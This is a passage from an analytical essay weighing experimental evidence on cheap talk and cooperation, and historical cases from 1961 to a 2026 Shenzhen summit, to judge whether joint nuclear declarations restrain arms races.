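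Khan ran two versions because Baliga and Sjöström's theory predicts that fear will lead everyone to arm when normal students have the 50% threshold, but not necessarily when they have the 33% one. Without talk, 26 of 40 students armed in the 50% version and 22 of 40 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Khan suspects that students don't reason through many layers of beliefs about each other's beliefs. If so, this also counts against Acharya and Ramsay's long chain of suspicion as a description of how people behave. A simpler explanation may be that normal students had little to gain by arming. Even if every aggressive and fairly aggressive student armed, a normal student in the 50% version would gain only about 8 pence on average by arming too.

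Talk had a larger effect than the theory can explain. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, both sides arm whenever a fairly tough "hawk" meets a "dove." With Khan's mix of types, that would happen in about half of all pairs. But in the version where the theory predicted that everyone would arm without talk, none of the 20 pairs that talked ended with both sides armed. Most fairly tough students must have held back, although they needed to be 98% sure that their partners would too, and one student in ten had a clear incentive to arm.

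The students may have held back to be fair or to keep a promise, and doing so cost them little. A fairly aggressive student who faced a 10% chance of an armed partner gave up about 25 pence on average by holding back. Free chat also combines several ways talk could affect choices, since students could reveal their motives, settle on an option and make promises in the same three minutes. So the experiment is good evidence that talk can stop an arms race between people with little to lose, but it doesn't show that talk works for the reason Baliga and Sjöström gave.

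### When a lie would pay

Charness tested Aumann's objection with 252 students in Barcelona. Most of them played a stag hunt for ten rounds with changing partners. In the main version, one student in each pair marked on a slip of paper which option they intended to play, and the partner read it before either chose. The sender always did better if the partner cooperated, so if Aumann was right, the slip should have made no difference.

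| Game and order of moves | Both cooperated |
|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 86% |
| Stag hunt, sender chooses before writing the message | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no message | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 2% |

When a sender announced cooperation on a slip, 94% of partners cooperated. Charness also tested a larger loss for students who trusted wrongly, which raised the trust threshold from 67% to 88% but hardly changed the results. This mildly supports the idea that statements still work when the stakes are high, although the largest loss was 70 pesetas, or about 47 cents.

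In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders said they would cooperate, but only about one in ten of those did, so a written promise did little to bind them. In the stag hunt, the written message therefore probably worked by helping both students settle on cooperation rather than by binding the sender.

Whether a message comes before or after the sender's choice may matter more for governments than it did for students. When senders chose before writing, two of the six groups cooperated almost all the time and two almost never did. On the strictest statistical test, these results did not differ significantly from those without messages. Weapons programs take years, so a leader who signs a declaration may already have decided what to build. A rival that suspects this should treat the signature like a message written after the choice was made.

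A declaration also differs from Charness's slips because all signatories make the statement, not just one side. In an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, which Charness describes, both players sent messages at once. They announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they couldn't communicate. After both players had announced cooperation, half of the choices were cooperative. In a similar game where a defector gained nothing by deceiving the partner, that share was 96%. When Charness reran their game with messages from only one side, both students cooperated 84% of the time. The difference may be due to the number of senders, the different students or the use of paper instead of computers.

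*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with information about a partner's previous choice. Messages worked better in games where they should have been credible, and information about the previous choice worked better in games where messages should not have been credible. This is a problem for states, because those that most need to see each other's conduct also have the most reason to hide it.

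### Speech and writing

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how talking affects cooperation in social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who talked face to face was more cooperative than about 89% of people who couldn't communicate, and the average person who used written messages was more cooperative than about 68% of them.

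*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) drew on six decades of research with more than 229,000 participants and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than any other feature it examined. It also found less cooperation where people's interests conflicted more, and the interests of military rivals can conflict severely.

These averages seem to contradict the theory that talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) investigates why talk works. In the experiment, 334 people in Amsterdam played one round of a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cheated a cooperator got 12 and two cooperators got 8 each. Some pairs met only after choosing, some sat together in silence for ten seconds before choosing, and others talked for two minutes first. Some of those who talked were not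 allowed to say anything that could turn out to be a lie, including promises.

Among players who had not yet met, 21% cooperated. Meeting in silence made little difference. Talking without promises raised cooperation to 43%, and talking freely raised it to 77%. He et al. attribute about 74% of the total increase to players judging whether their partner was cooperative, which is the revealed-intentions channel. They attribute the other 26% to reluctance to break a promise, which works more like a change in what a person wants. Promises contributed to both, because most people kept theirs, so partners could learn from them.

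In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, about 10% cooperated after a written message from one side, compared with 77% after two minutes of free conversation in the Amsterdam experiment. The gap is large even allowing for the different payoffs and rules. So when leaders hold a summit and issue a declaration, the meeting may do more to build trust than the text. But each student in Amsterdam controlled the choice that their partner was trying to predict. A president may be sincere and still not know what the next president will do, or what every weapons laboratory is doing now. Professional politicians may also be harder to read than students.

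Making a statement can affect the speaker as well as the listener. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter had players defend a position against possible challengers, with real money at stake. Threats that cost nothing to make deterred challengers early in the game, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight. Peaceful declarations might likewise make leaders more committed to peace, but the experiment tested only threats.

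### Targets that groups set and miss

A collective target differs from general talk by naming an amount the group should reach together. The best experiments on targets are about climate change. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of ten students contribute money to avoid a catastrophe that would strike if their total fell below a threshold. The students could first propose a group target and pledge their own contributions. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew what it was, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had little effect.

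*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes similar results from other experiments. It adds that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups with no threshold.

The reason is close to the difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each player €20 and everyone knows that 75 chips will prevent it. If the others have put in 74, the last chip is worth €20 to whoever adds it. If the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 100, the same chip lowers the risk by only 2 percentage points, worth 40 cents to the player who pays for it. The threshold for the catastrophe in the nuclear maxim is also uncertain, because no one knows how many warheads, or which deployments, would cause it.

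Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, measured how far a group's contributions can fall short of its own target. They put 195 students in groups of five, with 100 chips per group. Catastrophe was certain if a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and the risk fell steadily to zero at 100. Most chips were worth €1 to a student who kept them. Once a group had contributed 50, each further chip was worth about €0.45 to the contributor but €2.25 to the whole group, so students had a selfish reason to let the others contribute.

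Each group first set a target, using the median of its members' proposals. Each student then made a pledge before contributing in two stages. In a presentation, Barrett (2015) gave the averages for groups whose members didn't review each other's conduct. The last column applies the game's rule to each average.

| | Chips out of 100 | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Group target | 84.0 | 32% |
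| Total pledges | 74.7 | 51% |
| Actual contributions | 58.1 | 84% |

These groups chose a target that would have cut the risk by about two-thirds, but their contributions removed only about a sixth of it.

In other groups, students graded each other either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Grading raised the targets in two of these three versions and the pledges in all three, though not all of these increases were statistically significant. It had less effect on contributions, where the largest increase was 19%, when students knew that grading would come at the end, and even that could have been chance. Students who graded between the two stages based their grades on what others had already contributed and ignored their pledges.

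The pledges worked through the trust channel. Students who saw higher pledges expected more from the others, and those who expected more tended to contribute more. But high pledges came before both high and low contributions, while low pledges almost always came before low ones. A government's refusal to commit to a goal may therefore give a rival better evidence of what it will do than its agreement would.

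All of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had targets, so their experiment can't show whether having a target helped. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, included groups with no pledges. Their 371 participants in Singapore played in groups of three. Each player earned more by producing more, but total production raised everyone's risk of a disaster that would wipe out that round's earnings. With these payoffs, selfish players would each produce about 26 units, while the group would do best if each produced about 19.

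In some groups, players pledged limits, voted on them and then decided whether to join the agreement. Most joined and kept their pledges, yet production was no lower than in groups without pledges, because the limits they pledged were too loose. Fines for exceeding a pledge didn't help either, since players could avoid them by pledging looser limits. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection that high compliance with a treaty may only mean that its commitments were shallow.

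Del Ponte and colleagues review several other experiments in which non-binding pledges failed to raise contributions. They also describe a more encouraging experiment by Schmidt and Ockenfels, in which groups that negotiated a single commitment that applied to every member contributed more than groups whose members each chose their own. This result favors a joint text with the same limit for every signatory over separate national pledges, but a shared goal statement usually contains neither.

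The climate games leave out the worst danger in arms control, which is that a state that restrains itself may be attacked by one that doesn't. A student who contributes while others don't loses some money, but the others can't use what they saved to attack. Players also see each other's contributions. The games therefore resemble a world in which states mainly fear a shared disaster and can monitor each other well. Even under those conditions, contributions fell far short of the declared goal.

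### Common goals and what people want

In 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about 11 to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They split the boys into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and had them compete for prizes. The boys soon traded insults, raided each other's cabins and burned each other's flags. Bringing the groups together for meals and films didn't reduce the hostility. The researchers then created problems that neither group could solve alone, including a blocked water supply and a truck that everyone had to pull.

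Hostility fell over several days of such tasks. The share of boys' named friends who belonged to the other group rose from 6% to 36% among the Rattlers and from about 8% to 23% among the Eagles. This is the best-known evidence that a common goal can change what people want. But besides agreeing on a goal, the boys worked together repeatedly and saw the results. A declaration against nuclear war gives its signatories no such joint task, because they achieve its goal by not doing something, usually in separate countries and partly in secret.

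The study also has serious weaknesses. It had no comparison group that spent the same days without common tasks, so some of the hostility might have faded anyway. The researchers posed as camp staff and encouraged the rivalry. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry used archives and interviews to reconstruct an earlier camp that Sherif ran in New York State in 1953. The boys there stayed friendly despite the staff's provocations and grew suspicious of the adults, and Sherif abandoned the experiment. The 1953 camp casts more doubt on how easily competition produces hostility than on whether joint work reduces it, but it also shows how much the researchers shaped the famous result.

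Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. In Lebanon in 1963, Lutfy Diab had to stop his version before introducing common goals because fighting between the groups had become dangerous. Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) found little hostility among competing Scouts who already knew each other well.

Salma Mousa (2020) ran a stronger modern test with groups divided by real conflict. She studied amateur soccer leagues for Iraqi Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, randomly assigning some to all-Christian teams and others to teams with Muslim players. Christians on mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims months later and to sign up for a mixed team again. However, they were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslim strangers elsewhere. If governments work the same way, officials who run a joint project may come to trust their counterparts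 while their colleagues at home remain suspicious.

### How Chinese and American citizens read each other

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024). In a security dilemma, each side arms for defense but looks threatening to the other. The researchers found biases consistent with this dilemma in both publics. People tended to miss how threatening their own country's defensive actions could look from outside.

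Encouraging people to take the other side's perspective helped less than many scholars had expected. It could backfire, because people who thought about the other country's aims sometimes found them more threatening. A joint statement might backfire in the same way if it leads citizens to ask why a rival signed it. The experiments didn't test joint statements, but this possibility fits Jervis's warning that talk can lower trust as well as raise it.

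Citizens affect what leaders can risk politically, even though they don't decide whether to build a weapon. When the public sees a rival's every move as aggressive, domestic opponents can more easily call a declaration naive.

### From students to governments

Experiments on students and ordinary citizens may still show how political elites would respond. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared experiments run on both elites and the public and found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways.

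A bigger problem is that governments make decisions in groups. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between groups and individuals in situations like the prisoner's dilemma and found that groups were generally more competitive, which they attribute to greater fear and greed, the same motives that drive arming in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Most of the experiments on talk paired one person with another, so they probably overstate how well talk would work between two cabinets.

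Larger sums of money don't necessarily destroy cooperation. *Split or Steal?* (2012), by Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler, examined a British television show in which two contestants talked face to face and then secretly chose whether to share a jackpot that averaged over $20,000. If only one tried to steal it, that person took everything, and if both did, they got nothing. About half chose to share. Sharing was more common for small jackpots, but some contestants still chose to share large ones. However, a contestant whose partner stole got nothing either way, so trusting that partner left them no worse off than stealing would have. The show therefore tested greed at high stakes but not the fear of being caught unarmed, which no laboratory could ethically reproduce on the scale of a war.

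Khan's thesis also includes an experiment in which a third party recommended a course of action to players in an arms race game, as a hawkish domestic opponent might. Players armed more in some versions than they did without a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Unlike a president, who may lose an election to such an opponent, players could ignore the third party without penalty.

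Antonio Arechar, Anna Dreber, Drew Fudenberg and David Rand (2017) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer sometimes reversed their choices, so a partner couldn't tell a betrayal from an accident. In some versions, students could say what they had meant to do. Most told the truth, and communication raised cooperation when the rewards for mutual cooperation were high but reduced it when they were lower. States that can't see into each other's weapons programs face a similar uncertainty, so a declaration may help only if both already have a good deal to gain from restraint.

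## What followed joint statements on nuclear weapons

The stakes are higher in nuclear diplomacy than in laboratory experiments, because a government that wrongly trusts a rival could lose a war. But governments choose when to issue a declaration, and they may do so when they are already inclined to cooperate. This selection effect could explain much of what follows a declaration. Assessing each case below therefore requires knowing what the governments stated, what each believed beforehand, how they then behaved, and what else could explain their behavior.

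### The disarmament principles of 1961

On 20 September 1961, the American negotiator John McCloy and his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for disarmament talks. The goal was general and complete disarmament, in a world where "war is no longer an instrument for settling international problems." Disarmament was to proceed in stages under strict international control, and no stage was to give either side a military advantage.

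Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much reason to expect the other to disarm. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall, with Soviet backing, five weeks before their joint statement. On 1 September the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing after a pause of nearly three years, and the United States had followed two weeks later.

McCloy and Zorin also disagreed about inspections, as their letters of the same day show. The United States wanted inspectors to check the forces each side kept, as well as watch it destroy the rest. Zorin called checks on the remaining forces legalized espionage and refused them, and McCloy dropped the sentence about them to save the statement. A US intelligence estimate dated the next day may help explain the refusal. It estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than American officials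 had feared. Inspectors who counted the remaining missiles would have exposed this weakness, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

In October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, and a year later it put missiles in Cuba. The first agreements came only in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about fallout explain the timing better than the joint principles of 1961 do. Underground tests stayed legal because negotiators couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow, and both countries conducted most of their tests after signing the ban.

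The principles helped produce a negotiating forum. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly endorsed them along with a new committee in Geneva, where American and Soviet diplomats later worked out much of the NPT. The principles' goal, general and complete disarmament, never got beyond draft treaties.

### SALT I, which began with an agenda

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on strategic weapons without proclaiming a grand common goal beforehand. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The most important joint statement during the talks, issued in May 1971, was closer to an agenda than a statement of shared goals. The two governments announced that they would concentrate that year on limiting missile defenses and would also agree on some measures for offensive weapons. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev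 signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers.

Both sides could count launchers by satellite, so they didn't need inspectors. The freeze also required little change from the United States, which had no plans to build more launchers in those years. It was instead putting several warheads on each missile, which the freeze allowed. The limit on missile defenses required a bigger change. The Nixon administration had planned up to 12 sites and the treaty allowed two, although Congress was already reluctant to pay for most of the planned sites.

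SALT I therefore shows that governments can agree on limits without first agreeing on a distant goal. The two sides needed a narrow shared interest in avoiding an expensive race to build defenses, and a way to check each other's conduct. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the limits first and, three days later, a set of basic principles that rejected attempts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other."

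### The agreement of June 1973 and the October alert

On 22 June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. It was formally binding but set no limits or penalties, so in substance it was close to a shared goal statement. The two governments agreed that an objective of their policies was to remove the danger of nuclear war, and they promised urgent consultations if such a danger arose.

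The United States and the Soviet Union had different reasons for signing the 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled in *Years of Upheaval* (1982) that Brezhnev had originally wanted the two countries to renounce using nuclear weapons against each other. American officials feared that this would undermine their promise to defend Western Europe, and Kissinger spent a year weakening the text.

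Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October. Soviet leaders had learned of the attack a few days in advance and had flown their citizens' families out of both countries, but they did not consult Washington. Both superpowers then sent weapons to their allies. Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October to negotiate a ceasefire, the closest the two governments came to the consultations they had promised.

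The ceasefire broke down with an Egyptian army surrounded. On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that if the United States would not join him in sending troops, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone. That night Nixon's advisers put American forces around the world on a higher alert level, DEFCON 3, without telling Moscow first. In their reply to Brezhnev, they warned that unilateral action would violate the June agreement.

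The crisis eased within a day, once Egypt stopped asking for American and Soviet troops and the Security Council agreed to send a UN force without them. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings, wrote in *Inside the Kremlin during the Yom Kippur War* (1995) that the American alert puzzled and angered Soviet leaders, who decided not to respond with an alert of their own.

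Both governments wanted to avoid nuclear war as much in October as in June. That may have helped the Politburo hold back, but it also made the alert useful to the Americans. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling explained that when both sides dread a nuclear war, either can put pressure on the other by raising the risk of one, as in the game of chicken. A statement that confirms how much both sides fear nuclear war can therefore encourage threats as well as restraint.

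### The Geneva statement of 1985

Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, quotes the 1985 sentence in full. Reagan and Gorbachev introduced the maxim by citing their countries' "special responsibility" for peace. They then promised that neither would seek military superiority and called for early progress on halving their nuclear arsenals.

Both governments had already expressed the idea in public. Reagan had used the same words in 1982 and in his 1984 State of the Union address. In 1981 Brezhnev had said that anyone who started a nuclear war hoping to win it had decided to commit suicide. So each side could have learned little about the facts from the sentence, but each doubted whether the other meant it. In November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody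 intended one.

The best evidence that Geneva mattered comes from the Soviet side. Just after the summit, Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy aide a few months later, wrote in his diary that the arms race was continuing but that he could see a turning point in relations. In January 1986 he wrote that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race whatever happened, because Gorbachev believed no one would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. Gorbachev's *Memoirs* call the Geneva statement historic. The diary is stronger evidence, because memoirs tend to make a leader's decisions look wiser and more consistent than they were.

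The diary entries don't separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of the meeting. By Reagan's account, he and Gorbachev talked alone for about five hours in Geneva. In the Amsterdam experiment described earlier, two minutes of free conversation raised cooperation far more than written messages did in similar games. Gorbachev could also learn much more about Reagan in five hours of talking than from a sentence Reagan had been repeating since 1982.

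The timing also suggests that the sentence in the Geneva statement was not the main cause of the INF Treaty. Eleven months after Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. They left without an agreement because Gorbachev insisted on confining work on Reagan's missile defense program to the laboratory. They shared the same goal then as in 1987, when they signed the treaty.

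The Soviet position changed between the Geneva sentence and the treaty. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped requiring limits on missile defense as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had already stopped insisting that British and French missiles be counted, and it eventually agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. The United States had sought to eliminate this class of missiles since 1981. Reagan's position hardly changed, so if the Geneva sentence caused the treaty, it must have done so by changing Gorbachev's mind.

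Gorbachev also had economic reasons to make concessions. In his instructions before the Reykjavik summit, he warned that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. The price of oil, the main Soviet export, had roughly halved that year. But economic hardship alone does not force a leader to make concessions. Earlier Soviet leaders had spent a very large share of a stagnant economy on the military, and by most Western estimates Soviet military spending did not fall until 1989.

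Economic pressure and a lower fear of attack can combine to make a leader hold back from arming. In the stag hunt from the first section, *w*, the loss from holding back while the rival arms, is the damage from falling behind minus the money saved by not arming. Suppose the damage is 6 and the saving is 2, so *w* is 4 and the trust threshold is 67%. If a leader halves his estimate of the damage to 3, *w* falls to 1 and the threshold to 33%. If weapons also become harder to afford, so that the saving rises to 3, *w* falls to zero and he will hold back however little he trusts the other side. Chernyaev's diary and the Reykjavik notes suggest that Gorbachev came to expect both less damage from falling behind and a larger saving from not arming.

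Inspections did much to secure American cooperation. Reagan often repeated a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify," and under the INF Treaty each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspections allowed the Senate to approve the treaty without relying on Gorbachev's word. The START I treaty followed in July 1991 and limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. By then Gorbachev had largely dropped the link to missile defense in those talks too, and had announced a cut of 500,000 troops, a military sacrifice that offered more reassurance than signing a statement in Geneva could.

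The Geneva summit probably made it easier for Gorbachev to take those risks. But judging by the documents, the sentence itself played a small part at most, and no one has found a decision that depended on it.

### Two statements on one day in 2009

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev issued two joint statements when they met in London on 1 April 2009. In one, they committed their countries to achieving a world without nuclear weapons as a long-term goal. In the other, they ordered their negotiators to start work at once on a replacement for START I, which was due to expire that December. They specified that the new limits should be lower than those of a 2002 treaty and asked for a first report by July.

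The negotiators missed the December deadline by four months. Obama and Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. There was almost no progress toward the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In 2013 Obama proposed cutting deployed strategic warheads by up to another third, and Russia rejected the proposal. To win Senate votes for New START, his administration had also promised to spend more than $80 billion on the nuclear weapons complex over ten years.

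Because the same two leaders issued both statements on the same day, differences in trust or in relations between the countries can't explain why only one produced results. The instructions to negotiators set a deadline and specified what they had to produce. Both governments also already wanted this result, since neither wished to lose START I's inspections and data exchanges.

New START required little of Russia. When the treaty took effect, Russia reported 1,537 deployed strategic warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already below the limits of 1,550 and 700. The United States had to make some cuts. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call this a shallow agreement, although its inspections gave each side information it could not have collected alone.

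### North Korea's promises

In September 2005, after two years of talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs. The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea. The six governments agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action," but did not settle the order of the actions.

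Within a day of the joint statement, North Korea announced that it would not dismantle anything until it received a light-water reactor, which the other governments had agreed only to discuss at an appropriate time. In the same week, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and Macau's authorities froze about $25 million. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006.

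The statement still gave negotiators a common goal to return to after a crisis. In 2007 the six governments agreed on specific steps to carry it out. North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon that year and blew up the cooling tower in 2008. But the common goal did not help negotiators agree on inspections. The talks collapsed at the end of 2008 because North Korea would not accept the ones proposed, and it tested a second bomb in 2009.

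Trump and Kim Jong Un set a similar goal in Singapore in June 2018, when Kim committed to work toward the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula." American officials took this to mean that North Korea would give up its weapons. That December, North Korean state media said it also meant that the American nuclear threat to Korea had to be removed first. The second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended early when Trump rejected Kim's offer to close the Yongbyon nuclear complex in exchange for relief from the main sanctions. In 2022 North Korea resumed tests of intercontinental missiles and passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

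Kim had stopped nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, two months before the summit, so the Singapore statement can't have caused the pause. The statement mainly hid a disagreement by using a phrase that both leaders could sign. North Korea also has an unusually large *w*. Its officials often point to Libya, whose leader gave up his weapons program in 2003 and died in 2011 after a Western air campaign helped rebels overthrow him. A statement that both sides want peace does little to reassure a government that fears the same fate.

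### January 2022

The five nuclear powers affirmed the Reagan-Gorbachev maxim on 3 January 2022, when Russia already had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Russia launched its full-scale invasion 52 days later. On the first day, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later, he ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert.

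Russia has not used a nuclear weapon, so it has not broken the maxim on its narrowest reading. But the five governments had also written that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and that they would seek ways to avoid military confrontation. Putin used the fear of nuclear war to deter other countries from intervening in Russia's invasion, much as Schelling's argument would predict. The more firmly Western leaders believed that a nuclear war must never be fought, the more such a threat could restrain them.

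Russia's signature doesn't seem to have misled the other signatories about Ukraine. American officials kept warning publicly that Russia might invade. They treated the signature as uninformative about Russia's plans, as theorists of cheap talk would expect.

The January 2022 statement became a standard that others could cite. That autumn, when Western governments feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, the Russian foreign ministry publicly reaffirmed it. This gave the Russian government a way to lower the tension without appearing to back down. The statement should not be credited with Russia's restraint, which American warnings, Chinese and Indian disapproval and the doubtful military value of a nuclear strike could also explain.

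Russia's invasion of Ukraine damaged the U.S.-Russian dialogue on strategic stability more than it damaged the two countries' shared maxim on nuclear war. American and Russian officials had met three times under the Biden administration, but Washington broke off the talks after the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

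### Comparing the cases

| Case | Task the governments set | What followed | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 principles | Negotiate general disarmament | Partial test ban in 1963 | Cuban missile crisis |
| SALT I (no grand goal) | Limit missile defenses first | Two agreements in 1972 | Cost of the race |
| June 1973 agreement | Consult in a crisis | Nuclear alert after four months | Commitments to allies |
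| Geneva, 1985 | Speed up existing talks | Treaties in 1987 and 1991 | Soviet concessions and inspections |
| London, 2009 | Replace START I by December | New START in 2010 | START I was expiring |
| North Korea, 2005 | Trade actions in no fixed order | Nuclear test, then partial shutdown | Sanctions and fear of attack |
| North Korea, 2018 | Hold further talks | No agreement | Different meanings of the goal |
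| Five powers, 2022 | Continue dialogue | Invasion and nuclear threats | Russian aims in Ukraine |

Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and arms control treaties followed. Russia and the four other recognized nuclear-weapon states repeated those words in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Because the wording was the same, it can't explain the different outcomes. At the time of the statements, Gorbachev was looking for a way out of a military competition, while Putin was preparing to invade.

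A grand goal is neither necessary for an agreement, as SALT I shows, nor sufficient, as the 1973 and 2022 cases show. The cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that a goal can make an agreement somewhat more likely between governments that already have reasons to want one, but the evidence for it is thin. These cases are famous, and a fair test would also include the many forgotten summit communiqués, most of which probably led to nothing. It is also hard to say how long after a statement later events should be attributed to it, since Geneva would be classified as a failure if judged after one year.

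A well-defined task seems to matter more than an ambitious goal. Negotiators produced limits when leaders asked for a specific result that both sides could check, as in 1971 and 2009. But leaders may set such tasks only when they already expect to succeed, so giving negotiators a deadline could be a sign of willingness rather than a cause of agreement.

### Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed the maxim, which sets no numerical limits, on 19 November 2026, nine months after the last limits on American and Russian strategic forces had lapsed. Russia had suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Perry World House names the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear buildup as the main obstacles to keeping the treaty. Earlier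 in 2026, Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its central numerical limits informally while negotiators worked on a new framework, according to Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

The NPT review conference that spring was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. In 2022, an upcoming review conference had given the five powers a reason to sign a statement for show. That motive was weaker in Shenzhen, but the leaders had other motives. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026), Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research organization, judged that Putin gained credibility and an escape from "pariah status."

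The three governments had started with very different positions. Trump said his aim was denuclearization (Lotz 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). In October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov had said that the United States wanted to discuss disarmament, that China did not, and that Russia was ready either way (Kommersant 2026, *Песков*). China has a stockpile of about 600 warheads, the United States 3,700 and Russia 4,400, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures cited in Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. But China had only 100 to 200 in 2006, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by the end of the decade. A freeze would keep China's arsenal smaller than the other two, while American officials fear losing their lead if they wait.

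The declaration is weaker than its predecessors. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev also renounced military superiority. In 2022 the five powers named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal and promised to work against an arms race. The nuclear paragraph, in the full text published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, contains none of these statements, although all three governments had signed the 2022 text. Kimball calls the result "useful but woefully insufficient." Hilotin (2026) notes in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that the leaders set no deadline or negotiating format and did not commit to a new treaty. They may have wanted a short text, but it omits the word Trump had used most before the summit, which suggests that at least one of the other leaders would not accept that word.

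The leaders' separate remarks are more revealing than what they signed. Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building weapons, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his. He added that a country needs only about ten, but that deep cuts were "a hard thing" for him. At the White House the next day, he explained that it would be hard to accept a proposal for everyone to halve their arsenals, "especially when you're leading," and that he was not sure it could ever happen. TASS's *Trump doubts nuclear arsenals can be reduced* quotes these remarks. A president who values his lead this much has a lower *b*, the loss from arming against a restrained rival, and the maxim did not change that.

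Xi called nuclear weapons a sword of Damocles and said that states should ban and destroy them over time. He also urged the three countries to set up mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This could be an opening for negotiations, but Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said a day later that, as far as he understood, China's position had not changed.

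Putin was the most candid about how little the three had agreed on. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation 'hard to do psychologically'*, he told reporters that they had not set an ambitious goal and that nothing would compel anyone to comply. In the transcript Иванов published in *Владимир Путин*, Putin was asked what would come next and replied that only God knew. He did say he would like the meeting to have some continuation.

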